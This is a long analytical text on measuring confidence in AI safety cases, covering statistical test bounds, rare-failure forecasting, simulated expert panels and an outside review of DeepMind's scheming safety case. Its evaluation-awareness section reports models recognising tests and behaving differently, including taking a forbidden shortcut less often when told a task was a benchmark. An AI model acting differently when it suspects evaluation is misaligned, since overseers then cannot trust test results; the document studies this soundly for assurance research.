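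In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini show that an assessor who starts with no view about the failure rate, and so treats all rates as equally plausible, should give a system that has run for 10,000 hours without failing only a 50% chance of running for another 10,000. They concluded that other evidence, such as a careful development process or experience with similar systems, could not close a gap of several orders of magnitude between the reliability shown by testing and the reliability required.

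Neither paper rules out such reliable systems. An aircraft program may fail less than once in a billion hours, but nobody can establish that by testing it before release. Automated tests of a language model cost much less than flight hours, so developers can often afford 30,000 trials, but usually not three billion.

### Combining a clean run with prior belief

Assessors usually start with some view, perhaps based on a proof, a simple design or years of experience with a similar product. Bayesian inference combines this view with test results, but it normally requires a complete probability distribution over possible failure rates, which few people can honestly supply.

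*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains that conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only one or two beliefs. The method then considers every distribution that fits those beliefs and uses the least favourable one.

Suppose an assessor is 70% confident, before any testing, that a system fails at most once in 100,000 trials. The claim to be supported is a rate of at most 1 in 10,000. In the worst case, the 70% sits exactly at 1 in 100,000. The other 30% sits just above 1 in 10,000, where the claim is false but a clean run is as likely as it can be. After n trials without a failure,

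confidence = θ(1 − a)^n / [θ(1 − a)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

where θ is 0.7, a is 1 in 100,000 and p is 1 in 10,000. With 10,000 clean trials, the first term is 0.7 × 0.905, or 0.633, and the second is 0.3 × 0.368, or 0.110. Confidence in the claim is 0.633 / 0.743, or 85%.

The result depends heavily on the starting belief:

| Prior confidence in 1 in 100,000 | Confidence in 1 in 10,000 after 30,000 clean trials | Clean trials needed for 95% |
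|---|---|---|
| 10% | 62% | 57,000 |
| 50% | 94% | 33,000 |
| 70% | 97% | 23,000 |
| 90% | 99% | 8,300 |

The first row corrects a common misreading of the zero-failure bound. A run of 30,000 trials with no failures would be surprising if the failure rate were 1 in 10,000 or higher, but that doesn't make a lower rate 95% probable. A sceptic who thought such a low rate very unlikely before the trials may still doubt it afterwards.

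The method is conservative about everything except the stated belief, which is an argument confidence with all the usual weaknesses. An assessor who can't choose between a stated belief of 50% and one of 90% doesn't know whether 8,300 trials are enough or four times as many are needed. It is better to report the whole table than only the convenient row.

The worst-case distribution also depends on the question. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), which applies the method to self-driving cars, warns that no single distribution is the worst for every purpose, and that using the wrong one always gives an overly optimistic answer. For the assessor with 70% prior confidence and 10,000 clean trials, the distribution used above gives a 31% chance of getting through the next 100,000 trials without a failure. The true worst case, which puts the remaining 30% of prior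 probability at a failure rate of about 1 in 28,000, gives 28%. Salako (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derived the worst case for this kind of question about future operation.

The formula also assumes that trials are independent, but slight variations on a few hundred prompts are not independent trials. The 2022 paper extends the method to tests that may be correlated.

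### Extrapolating from the most dangerous questions

Unlike most software, a language model can give different answers to the same question, so a question it almost always refuses may still get a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance of a harmful answer the question's elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A test of 1,000 questions may produce no harmful answer and still show which questions came closest to getting one.

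Their forecast has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of every test question, either by sampling many answers or by reading off the probability that the model gives to a particular harmful answer.
2. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and keep the ten highest.
3. Fit a straight line that relates these scores to the logarithm of the share of questions scoring at least as high.
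4. Extend the line to the number of questions expected in use.

For example, suppose the highest probability is typically 1 in 1,000,000 among 100 questions and 1 in 10,000 among 1,000 questions. The number of zeros has fallen by a third, from six to four. If this trend continues, that number falls by a third again with every tenfold increase in questions. The highest probability would then be about 1 in 460 among 10,000 questions and 1 in 60 among 100,000.

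To test their forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used sets of 100 to 1,000 questions to predict the highest elicitation probability in separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 questions to predict 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores, not just the highest, was too low in 72% of cases.

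The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the remaining 28% must have been off by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average.

Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed sentence, which is easy to compute but misses other harmful answers. In a smaller test with sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts correctly predicted when the highest probability would exceed 50% in 75% of cases. Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, gave no margin of error for their forecasts, and drew the test questions and the "deployment" questions from the same source.

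A forecast that may be wrong by a factor of ten can still give a useful warning, though it can't establish whether a rate is below 1 in 10,000. If it predicts that some question will get a harmful answer one time in 60, a developer has good reason to fix the problem before release, even if a test found no failures.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also estimates the risk of each question and then forecasts the risk of untested questions. If a share q of all questions exceeds some danger level, the chance that n questions include at least one of them is 1 − (1 − q)^n. If one question in 100,000 exceeds that level, a service that answers 100,000 questions has a 63% chance of receiving at least one.

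### Reweighted samples and model internals

A tester can also use importance sampling, which makes a rare failure more common in the test and then corrects the estimated rate to compensate. Suppose the sorter fails on one message in a million, always because of a certain rare phrase. If the tester finds the phrase and makes it 10,000 times as common in the test messages, the sorter fails on one message in 100. Each failure then counts as only a ten-thousandth of a failure, so ten failures in 1,000 tests give an estimated rate of 10 / 10,000 / 1,000, which is the correct one in a million. Ordinary sampling would need millions of messages, but the tester wouldn't have to find the phrase first.

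*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared importance sampling with extrapolating from a model's internal states. On small models, importance sampling was more accurate, and both methods beat ordinary sampling.

A follow-up from July 2026, Parulekar and Liu's *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, is less encouraging. They used three tiny models with one, two and four layers. The rare event was a model ranking one particular token first, which happened for between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion inputs. They knew the true rates because Wu and Hilton had already run more than 4 billion random inputs of each kind through the models.

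Importance sampling often estimated a rate of exactly zero because the search never found an input that triggered the event. Zero is the most dangerous answer for a release decision. The best of the older methods based on internal states splits each state into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, so 10,000 states yield 100 million combinations. It never gave zero, but it treats the parts as independent and overestimated the rates, most of all for the rarest events.

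Wu and Hilton's comparison hid some of this because they adjusted the estimates before scoring them, using a formula fitted to the true probabilities. A tester wouldn't have those probabilities in practice. Such a formula can turn an estimate of zero into a reasonable positive number, which may partly explain why importance sampling did better in their results.

Parulekar and Liu's method approaches the event in stages. If a tenth of the simulated internal states pass each of five successively harder thresholds, the estimated probability is 0.1 to the fifth power, or 1 in 100,000. This method was less biased than recombining parts, but its errors varied more from token to token. It won or tied when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, but the older method won when underestimates counted much more, because that method tended to overestimate. A regulator worried about severe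 harm should therefore decide how much worse an underestimate is before comparing methods. Otherwise, a developer could choose the penalty that favours its preferred method.

Even the true rates were uncertain for the rarest events, since an event with a probability of one in a billion turns up only about four times in 4 billion inputs. A larger problem is that the estimates were tested on single tokens from a four-layer model, while the claim about the coding agent concerns harmful acts by an agent that works for hours. Nobody has validated the estimates on anything close to that, so they can help testers search for failures but can't yet support a figure of 1 in 10,000.

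### When the model suspects a test

Every method in this section assumes that test cases and deployment cases are exchangeable. A change in patients or season can break that assumption, and so can a capable language model that behaves differently when it detects a test.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) examines models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

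This finding doesn't change the arithmetic of a statistical bound. If a model has no failures in 30,000 independent trials, the bound of 1 in 10,000 still holds for the test conditions. The 96% also doesn't show that the model behaved better than it would have otherwise, because it may have considered the possibility and dismissed it, or acted the same way regardless. The tests could even be representative if the model had the same suspicion equally often in real use.

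But an assessor can no longer assume that the bound applies to real use. If the same 96% applied to all 30,000 trials, and the assessor trusted only the 1,200 in which the model didn't consider that it might be in a test, the bound would weaken from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 400. Even those 1,200 may be suspect, because *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that researchers who examined an earlier Mythos model's internal states found that it recognised tests without mentioning this in its reasoning.

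The direction of the error isn't obvious either. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when peralice added a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the line made little difference (57% and 53%). This was a quick experiment on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If suspicion of a test reduced severe failures by the same factor of about five, a measured limit of 1 in 10,000 would mean a limit of about 1 in 2,000 in use.

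Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI found the opposite in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. All six models they studied did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose changed the results substantially, in a direction that depended on whether the stated purpose was correct. A model that misunderstands a test may therefore look more dangerous than it is.

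Developers could measure how awareness of a test affects a model's behaviour by running the same cases with and without signs of a test, but they rarely publish such figures. Anthropic's reviewers judged that this awareness had shaped a real choice in 43% of the transcripts from its automated audits of Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Even a good measurement of the effect on common shortcuts might not apply to harm that occurs once in 10,000 deployments.

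Until such measurements exist, an assessor should treat good and bad results differently. A clean run may only show how the model behaves when it suspects a test. But Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. If a test is planned for 30,000 clean trials, a single harmful act therefore means the system has failed, even if the model wrote beforehand that nothing in the test was real.

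## Testing the method with assessors and against outcomes

Scoring a safety case takes much more judgement than counting failures against a set definition, because people choose most of the inputs. If the hospital's assessor enters 90% for one claim and 80% for another, the score depends on the assessor as much as on the formula. A test of the method therefore has to include the people who will use it.

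Graydon and Holloway propose three such tests:

- Several assessors apply the method to the same safety case. If their results differ widely, the method isn't measuring confidence.
- Several teams write a safety case for the same system. Their arguments will differ, but if acceptable ones get very different scores, the method may be too sensitive to how people write.
- Researchers compare scores with accident records. If systems with higher scores don't have fewer accidents and incidents, the method isn't measuring confidence.

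Passing the first two tests proves little, because a method that always reports medium confidence would pass both. Its flaw would show only when its reports were compared with the accident records.

Researchers can learn more from the first two tests by including systems that deserve different scores. Suppose they choose six message sorters, some good and some dangerous. Two teams write a safety case for each, and five assessors score every case. Say the standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) is 5 points between systems, 5 points between safety cases for the same system, and 10 points between assessors of the same case. The squares of these figures add up to 25 + 25 + 100 = 150, so only 25/150, or 17%, of the variation in single scores reflects the system. Averaging ten assessors' scores would raise that share to 25/60, or 42%. Adding more assessors could never raise it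 above 50%, because they would all be reading the same safety case. A method that always answers "medium" would show no variation between the six systems, so researchers could detect the flaw without waiting for an accident.

### An experiment with students

Only one of the twelve methods that Graydon and Holloway reviewed came with an experiment. Its inventors, Cyra and Górski, recruited 31 final-year master's students in information technology and gave them a two-hour lecture on this kind of argument. They split the students into three groups, one for each kind of argument step. Each student got five simple arguments in which the supporting claims or arguments were already rated, and rated each conclusion on a verbal scale with levels such as "with high confidence" and "with very high confidence".

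When students rated the same conclusion twice, their two ratings differed by 0.62 to 1.03 steps, depending on the kind of argument and on what they were rating. The method's results differed from the students' ratings by 0.66 to 1.10 steps. (All four figures are root-mean-square differences, which give extra weight to large gaps.)

The method's error looks smaller when compared with the students' own inconsistency. If a student's two ratings are equally noisy, a gap of 0.62 to 1.03 steps between them means that each is about 0.44 to 0.73 steps from the student's average opinion. Even a perfect model of that average would miss single ratings by that much. The method therefore imitated the students fairly well, but an error of a whole step could easily change a release decision if the rule required "very high" confidence.

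Graydon and Holloway call the results encouraging but find two main weaknesses. Cyra and Górski used the same ratings of arguments to set the method's conversion functions and to test the method, so it may work only on those arguments. They could have avoided this with cross-validation, for example by fitting the functions to 25 students' ratings, testing them on the other six students' ratings, and repeating this with different groups left out. Their papers don't mention cross-validation. The other weakness is that a few students and a few simple arguments may not represent experienced assessors and real safety cases.

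A more basic problem is that "accuracy" in this experiment meant agreement with the students. If people generally misjudge such arguments, a method fitted to their ratings will reproduce the mistake. The consistency figures also compare each student with himself or herself, so they don't show whether different assessors agree.

### What experts and practitioners think

In the other study of users, Nair and colleagues surveyed 21 safety experts, whom they had selected themselves or recruited through LinkedIn. They showed the experts a presentation of the method and asked whether using the method would lead to more accurate assessments of safety evidence. Four strongly agreed, nine agreed and eight neither agreed nor disagreed.

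Graydon and Holloway object that people in surveys often give the answer they think the researchers want, and that the papers describe no precautions against this, such as hiding the hypothesis. The experts also had no data to judge accuracy from. Thirteen of them expected better accuracy from a method whose published rule for putting results into words always gives "Medium".

Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners about how they gain confidence in a safety case. The practitioners had an average of 16 years in safety assurance, in industries such as carmaking, aviation, defence and rail. All 19 had used review by colleagues or independent experts. Twelve had looked for defeaters, nine had used checklists, and five had used reviews that examine every step of the argument. Only two had applied a quantitative method to a real system.

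Thirteen had a negative opinion of quantitative methods, and they gave several reasons:

- Nobody knows whether the methods work, and a baseless number may be worse than none because people trust numbers.
- A few numbers can't convey everything that matters in a safety case.
- A regulator told that confidence is 86% would ask for proof, and the answer would be hard to defend.
- Experts who understand a process well may still be unable to express that understanding as a number.

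Nine of the 19 also raised subjectivity as a barrier to assessing confidence. One practitioner asked whom to trust if "I put some numbers, and you put totally different numbers". Graydon and Holloway's first test addresses the same concern.

Like Nair's survey, these opinions can't show whether a method is accurate. Eleven of the 13 critics knew of quantitative methods but had never used one on a real system. Of the two people who had, one was positive and the other's opinion was unclear. The interviews don't establish that review works either, and one participant thought people rely on it too much. The participants came from the researchers' professional networks, so the proportions may not hold for the whole field.

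One interview participant said their company had written a safety case for each release of its product. When the company began looking for defeaters, it found about 25 problems that the earlier work had missed, and about 12 of them were hard to fix. This is one person's account, but it reports what the method found rather than just a favourable opinion of it.

Diemert, one of the interviewers, later designed a method with these complaints in mind. The method, described in *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2026), lets assessors express belief in words such as "very high" and calculates with those words. He tried it on part of a safety case for a prototype ventilator. The assessment took about four hours and produced "high" belief, which met the threshold he had set. But he was the only assessor, and he had to invent some of the evidence and all of the operating data. The method has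 not yet been put through the first of the tests that Graydon and Holloway proposed ten years earlier. Diemert acknowledges that he can't rule out confirmation bias and that studies with several users are still needed.

### Replacing the experts with language models

Tests with human experts are slow and expensive. Many fields collect expert estimates with the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and revise their own. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that a three-round study typically takes three to four months. One risk assessment of five American nuclear plants involved several hundred experts and took several years.

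In their 2025 study of a cyber misuse case, Barrett and colleagues replaced the experts with 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They tested this panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. All the questions had known outcomes and had appeared after the period covered by the model's training data. The procedure for each question was as follows:

1. Each instance played one of 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst, and gave a probability between 0% and 100%. A high sampling temperature made the answers more varied.
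2. If the standard deviation of the 50 answers was below 10 points, the process stopped.
3. Otherwise, every instance saw the answers and their summary and tried again, for at most five rounds.
4. The final forecast was a weighted average. Instances whose answers changed least between rounds counted most.

The panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus forecasters on these questions, even though the forecasters could use news that was unavailable to the model. Barrett and colleagues attribute this to the panel's less extreme probabilities. But good calibration doesn't show that the panel assigned higher probabilities to likely events than to unlikely ones.

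They also checked whether disagreement within the panel was a warning of error. The panel was wrong more often on questions where its members disagreed more, with a p-value of 0.053. If disagreement were unrelated to error, a pattern at least this strong would still appear about 5.3% of the time. That is just above the usual 5% cutoff, but a result just below it would have been hardly more convincing. The result is a hint worth following up with more questions.

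Barrett and colleagues then had the panel estimate how likely eight defeaters of the safety case were to hold. They ran it ten times, and each estimate varied by only 4 to 7 points between runs, which they present as a benefit of the approach. But this shows only that the estimates are repeatable. Seven of the eight defeaters got between 62% and 73%, while the eighth, that models scheme and get around fine-tuning, got 19%. The seven may be about equally likely to hold, but the small variation between runs isn't evidence that they are. Fifty instances of one model share the same training, so averaging their answers removes random variation but not any error they share.

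### Whether forecasting skill carries over to safety claims

Unlike Metaculus questions, many safety claims have no set date on which the answer becomes known. One of the eight defeaters was that aggregated test scores miss an AI system's real capabilities, and no single event will settle that. Another was that developers have an incentive not to shut a system down, which may become clear only in an emergency.

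Lorenz and Fritz explain that an attacker's chance of breaking into a target cannot be tested directly. It is a rate for attackers with certain skills and a certain kind of target, under stated assumptions, and one successful attack is compatible with many different rates. They therefore tested panels of five simulated experts on a substitute with known answers, the success rates of AI agents on three cybersecurity benchmarks. Each panel estimated one agent's success rate after seeing the other agents' results.

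For GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between estimates and true success rates was 0.91 to 0.98, and the average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Using the average of the other agents' results as the estimate would have given errors of 12 to 20 points. The panels used the information they were given, since the correlation turned negative on two of the three benchmarks when the researchers hid the names of the agents and benchmarks.

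This is better evidence than the Metaculus test because the questions concern AI capabilities. But estimating a missing result from similar known ones is easier than answering most safety questions. On one benchmark, the estimates were least accurate when the agent with the missing result was better than all those the panel had seen. A developer releasing a more capable model is often in that position. The panels' stated ranges were also too narrow, containing the true value only 39% to 80% of the time. Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading the ranges as calibrated intervals.

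They also compared simulated experts with human ones. Two human panels had estimated how likely an attacker was to develop working malware with the help of AI models of varying ability, and the panels' estimates differed by an average of 16.6 points. GPT-5.1's estimates were only 5 points from the first panel's, which is a good result if that panel was right, but nobody knows whether it was. The gap between the human panels matters more to an assessor, because a release threshold can't depend on an input that changes that much with the choice of experts.

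Discussion can make a panel's agreement misleading. In a test on ransomware, simulated experts with the same underlying model but different roles differed by 2.4 points in the first round and by 0.5 points after discussion. For experts with the same role but different models, the gap fell only from 4.8 to 4.4 points. Lorenz and Fritz conclude that first-round disagreement and disagreement between models are better signs of uncertainty than the final spread. A procedure that continues until its panel agrees, like Barrett and colleagues', discards some of that information.

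Different models can also make the same mistake. The ransomware questions came from *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), and one was about the size of ransoms. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay $550,000. In both models' panels, four of the five simulated experts multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000, although the question was only about victims who pay. The researchers found the error by reading the written explanation that came with each estimate, and clearer wording fixed it.

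Human forecasters' record on AI gives little support to the idea that forecasting skill carries over from one subject to another. In 2022, a tournament on threats to humanity included 169 experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records). Its organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, reviews the first 38 resolved questions in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts.

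The institute also compared forecasters' accuracy on these questions with their beliefs about catastrophic risks by 2100, and all the correlations were close to zero. So short-term accuracy was no guide to whose long-term estimates to believe, at least in this group and with only 38 questions. The tournament does support using panels, because the median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, though it was no more accurate than extending current trends.

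People who model AI risk use simulated experts because they have few alternatives. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) combines them with human experts, since no direct formula connects a model's capabilities to the harm it could do. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a workshop report from September 2026, records participants' concern that simulated experts are new and lack empirical validation. Participants also strongly wanted to test them, because human experts are scarce, expensive and rarely know both AI and the field at risk. For now, a simulated panel can help an assessor find ambiguous questions and inputs on which models disagree, but its average shouldn't be treated as a measurement in a release calculation.

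### Checking scores against outcomes

The third of Graydon and Holloway's tests avoids the problem of whose judgement to use as the standard. Suppose researchers follow 100 releases that a method scored at 99%. If the score is accurate, they should expect one failure, but chance could produce none or several. They need to decide beforehand how many would count against the method:

| Failures among 100 releases | Chance if 99% are safe | Chance if 95% are safe |
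|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 26% | 96% |
| 3 or more | 8% | 88% |
| 4 or more | 2% | 74% |
| 5 or more | 0.3% | 56% |

Four is a sensible cutoff. It would wrongly reject an accurate method only 2% of the time, and it would catch a method whose true figure is 95% about 74% of the time. Catching such a method matters because the hospital's release threshold of about 98% lies between 95% and the accurate method's figure.

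A study of this size can't detect smaller errors. If 98% of the releases are safe, the chance of four or more failures is only 14%. It would take roughly 1,000 releases to distinguish 98% from 99% about as reliably as this study distinguishes 95% from 99%. The calculation also assumes that the releases fail independently. If 30 of them use the same language model, one flaw in that model could cause 30 failures.

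The researchers should also include systems with lower scores, because a method that scored every system at 99% would pass this test whenever 99% of releases happened to be safe. Suppose they add 100 releases scored at 90%. If the method is accurate, they should expect about one failure in the group scored at 99% and ten in the group scored at 90%. If they find five in each, the total of ten is close to the expected eleven, but the scores did not help identify which systems were riskier.

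Low-scoring releases are hard to find if organisations use the method. A hospital that holds back every system below 98% never learns whether a system that scored 80% would have been safe. The best time for the study is therefore before anyone relies on the scores, when assessors can score systems that organisations will release regardless.

"Failure" also needs a definition that doesn't depend on luck, so it is better to check whether the top claim was true than whether anyone was harmed. A sorter that misses 6% of urgent messages may go a year without seriously harming anyone, while a sorter within its limit may still miss the message that mattered most. For the hospital's sorter, doctors could review messages from its first year in use and count how many urgent ones it had marked routine.

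No such study of the twelve methods exists. Graydon and Holloway point out that accidents are rare and that safety arguments are usually confidential. Diemert and colleagues add that companies don't want to publish trade secrets or the risks they have accepted. There are also few scores to collect, because only two of the 19 practitioners in their study had calculated one for a real system. An organisation that releases five systems a year would need 20 years to reach 100 releases, and it would probably have changed the method by then.

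### Substitutes for accident records

Researchers can plant flaws in safety cases so that they know which ones the method should catch. Suppose they take 40 sound safety cases and put a serious flaw into 20 of them, such as test results from a different model. Assessors who don't know which cases are flawed then score all 40. If 18 of the flawed cases and 5 of the sound ones fall below the threshold, the method catches 90% of the flaws and delays a quarter of the sound systems. Comparing these results with those of a second group of assessors, who use a checklist without scores, would show whether the scores improved the assessors' judgments.

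This kind of test measures discrimination well, but it can't show how often a case that passes in practice is unsafe, because the researchers chose how many cases to plant flaws in. With half the cases flawed, about 12% of those that pass are unsafe. If only 5% of real cases are flawed, then with the same method and assessors, 0.7% of those that pass would be unsafe. The planted flaws are also limited to those the researchers thought of, and assessors may be worse at noticing others.

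Past projects contain flaws that nobody planted. The company that found 25 overlooked problems could give its earlier safety cases to outside assessors and see whether the releases with the worst problems get the lowest scores. The assessors should see only documents that existed at the time of release, with names removed, since anyone who recognises a famous accident will find reasons for a low score. Simulated experts need a stricter rule, because the accident may be in their training data. If researchers pick 20 systems that had accidents and 20 that didn't, the study again tests discrimination and can't check whether claims made with 99% confidence are true 99% of the time.

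Near misses are more common than accidents, so they give results sooner. At the hospital, one would be an urgent message that the sorter marked routine and a nurse happened to notice in time. Near misses can show that a highly scored system is failing in a way its safety case ruled out. But the number reported also depends on how willing people are to report them, so a careful hospital may report more than a careless one with a worse sorter. To compare hospitals fairly, researchers would need to look for near misses the same way everywhere, for instance by having doctors reread the same number of randomly chosen "routine" messages at each hospital every month.

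## Giving a verdict and reporting it

These tests usually give mixed results. For example, an assessor might reproduce the method's examples but also find two counterexamples, and people who scored the same safety case might agree only roughly. Such a method may be good enough to help an engineer decide where to look but far too weak to base a release decision on. The verdict should therefore state what people may do with the figure the method produces.

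### Four roles for a confidence figure

| Role | What the figure may do | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | None, since every method starts here |
| Prompt for further investigation | Add a check, but never cancel one | Outsiders can reproduce the examples, and the items it flags have problems more often than items picked at random |
| One input among several | Tip a close decision | All of the above. It also passes the extreme cases that matter for this use, different assessors get similar results, and people decide better with it in a realistic trial |
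| Pass/fail threshold | Release or block a system by itself | All of the above. Outcomes for similar systems also match the figure near the threshold, under a rule that someone fixed beforehand |

This ladder is the reference's own, and no standards body has endorsed it. A method belongs on the highest step for which the evidence is complete. Averaging the results instead would let reproducible examples make up for missing evidence of accuracy, which is the same flaw found in methods that let strong evidence hide a failure.

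Even a method used only to prompt investigation needs some evidence behind it, because checks take time. Suppose the hospital's assessors check the ten claims that a method scored lowest and ten others picked at random. They find real problems with four of the low-scoring claims and one of the others. If the scores were meaningless, a result at least this favourable would still occur by chance about 15% of the time, so the assessors should repeat the comparison with more claims.

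When a safety case's score is one of several inputs to a decision, people can count evidence twice, because the score comes from the same evidence that the decision-maker reads elsewhere in the file. An executive who sees a good test result, and then a good score based largely on that test, may feel doubly reassured. The assessor should say what the score adds to the reviewers' written findings.

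Whether a method can be given the top role depends largely on how quickly its scores can be checked against outcomes. Doctors can label a few thousand messages and find out how often the sorter's scores above 90% are wrong. But each release provides only one outcome for checking a score for a whole safety case, so it takes roughly 1,000 releases to tell 98% from 99%.

### What published scales would catch

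The best-known scale of maturity is technology readiness levels, which NASA began developing in the 1970s. They run from 1, when someone has observed the basic principles, to 9, when the finished system has worked in real operation. Browne and Bailey (2025) argue in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* that these levels suit hardware better than AI. A model can reach level 7, a prototype in its operating environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data.

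A method for scoring safety cases could move up this scale without being accurate. It would count as proven in operation if regulators used it on real cases for ten years, even if nobody compared the scores with outcomes.

Lavin and colleagues published a version of technology readiness levels for machine learning in 2022, with levels from 0 to 9. Reviewers decide at each level whether a project may continue, and a card kept with the project records its data, tests and known weaknesses.

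Engineers who simulate crashes or heat flow face a problem closer to the assessor's, because they too must decide how far to trust a calculated figure. Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, published its Predictive Capability Maturity Model in 2007. The model's users grade six aspects of a simulation from 0 to 3. Higher grades correspond to uses where more depends on the result, from exploratory studies up to certification. NASA wrote its standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. The first version has eight factors, each graded from 0 to 4.

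The published work most similar to the four roles is the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) 2023 guidance on simulations that support applications for medical devices. Under the guidance, a company states which question the model helps to answer, how much the decision relies on the model, and how much harm a wrong decision could do. The company then sets goals for its evidence based on these answers.

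The table applies each scale to the method that averaged 21 hazards, where one worthless proof lowered the score only from 0.801 to 0.765.

| Scale | What it grades | Would it reveal the hidden failure? | Would it reveal that nobody has checked accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology readiness levels | Demonstrations in increasingly realistic settings | No | No |
| Machine-learning version | The same, plus data, code and reviews | Only if a reviewer tries refuting one claim | Probably |
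| Sandia's model | Realism, correct code and calculations, comparison with experiments, uncertainty | Possibly, through sensitivity analysis | Yes |
| NASA-STD-7009 | Similar aspects, plus the origin of the inputs and the people's qualifications | Possibly, through sensitivity analysis | Yes |
| FDA guidance | Evidence in proportion to the model's influence and the possible harm | Only if the company's goals include extreme cases | Yes |

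Sensitivity analysis measures how much the result changes when one input does. It would show how little the score fell, but an analyst might be pleased with that, because a stable result is normally a good sign in a simulation. A result that barely changes with one input is a fault in an argument that needs every hazard to be under control.

The schemes for simulations would be better at exposing missing evidence because they require a comparison with reality. A method that has never been compared with reality would get the lowest grade on that requirement, which is enough to keep it from setting the pass mark. Someone would still have to try extreme cases to find the method's flaw.

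Browne and Bailey's own proposal comes closer. One of its five criteria, "justified confidence", calls for aggressive stress tests and deliberate attempts to break the system. But they designed the proposal for military AI systems and leave decision-makers to judge whether the measured error rate is acceptable. AI developers can't simply adopt an older standard either. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most AI risk standards address narrow systems and predate today's general-purpose models.

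### An outside review of a real AI safety case

In April 2026, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reported what an outside team could establish about Google DeepMind's published safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind had argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, because scheming on that scale would take both great stealth and awareness of its own situation, and the model lacked the necessary abilities. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, about four person-months in total.

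The reviewers could not tell which decision the case was meant to inform. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites it, but a later DeepMind framework describes this approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers applied the standards for a deployment decision, so if DeepMind meant the case only as research, some of their criticism is too harsh.

DeepMind had not said how much harm counts as "severe" either, so the reviewers had to choose their own limits: losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

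Then they looked for counterexamples to the premise that severe harm requires great stealth. One was the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. The other was a 2012 incident at the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million after its faulty software sent millions of orders in 45 minutes.

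DeepMind's argument relied partly on the claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. CrowdStrike is a good counterexample to that claim, even though it was an accident and not scheming. Knight Capital is a weaker one, because its loss was less than half the reviewers' limit.

The reviewers rated the evidence on a five-step verbal scale, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. For both stealth and situational awareness, they found moderate confirmation that the model did poorly on DeepMind's tests, but only weak confirmation that it lacked these abilities in real use.

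They gave no numerical weights in their main text. Calculating weights would have required them to estimate how likely each test result was if the claim was true and if it was false. They considered such estimates highly subjective, and the pieces of evidence overlapped. More precise arithmetic also would not have resolved the main disagreement, which was about whether the tests measured the right thing. The two reviewers who weighed the evidence found the exercise valuable but its outputs "not directly useful".

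The reviewers also did not assess confidence in the top claim. They argue that such an assessment is most useful once the logic is sound and the developer has dealt with the defeaters, and this case still had unresolved ones. Leaving it out did little harm, because the review's list of undefined terms, missing documents and doubtful premises gives DeepMind something to fix, which a score such as 40% would not have done.

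DeepMind clarified the top claim before the review and was given a chance to comment on a draft. The paper's main text reports no comments from the company, so readers get only one side of the argument. The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe to deploy, to offset the developer's bias. One of them, Robin Bloomfield, co-invented the framework they used.

### How AI developers state their confidence

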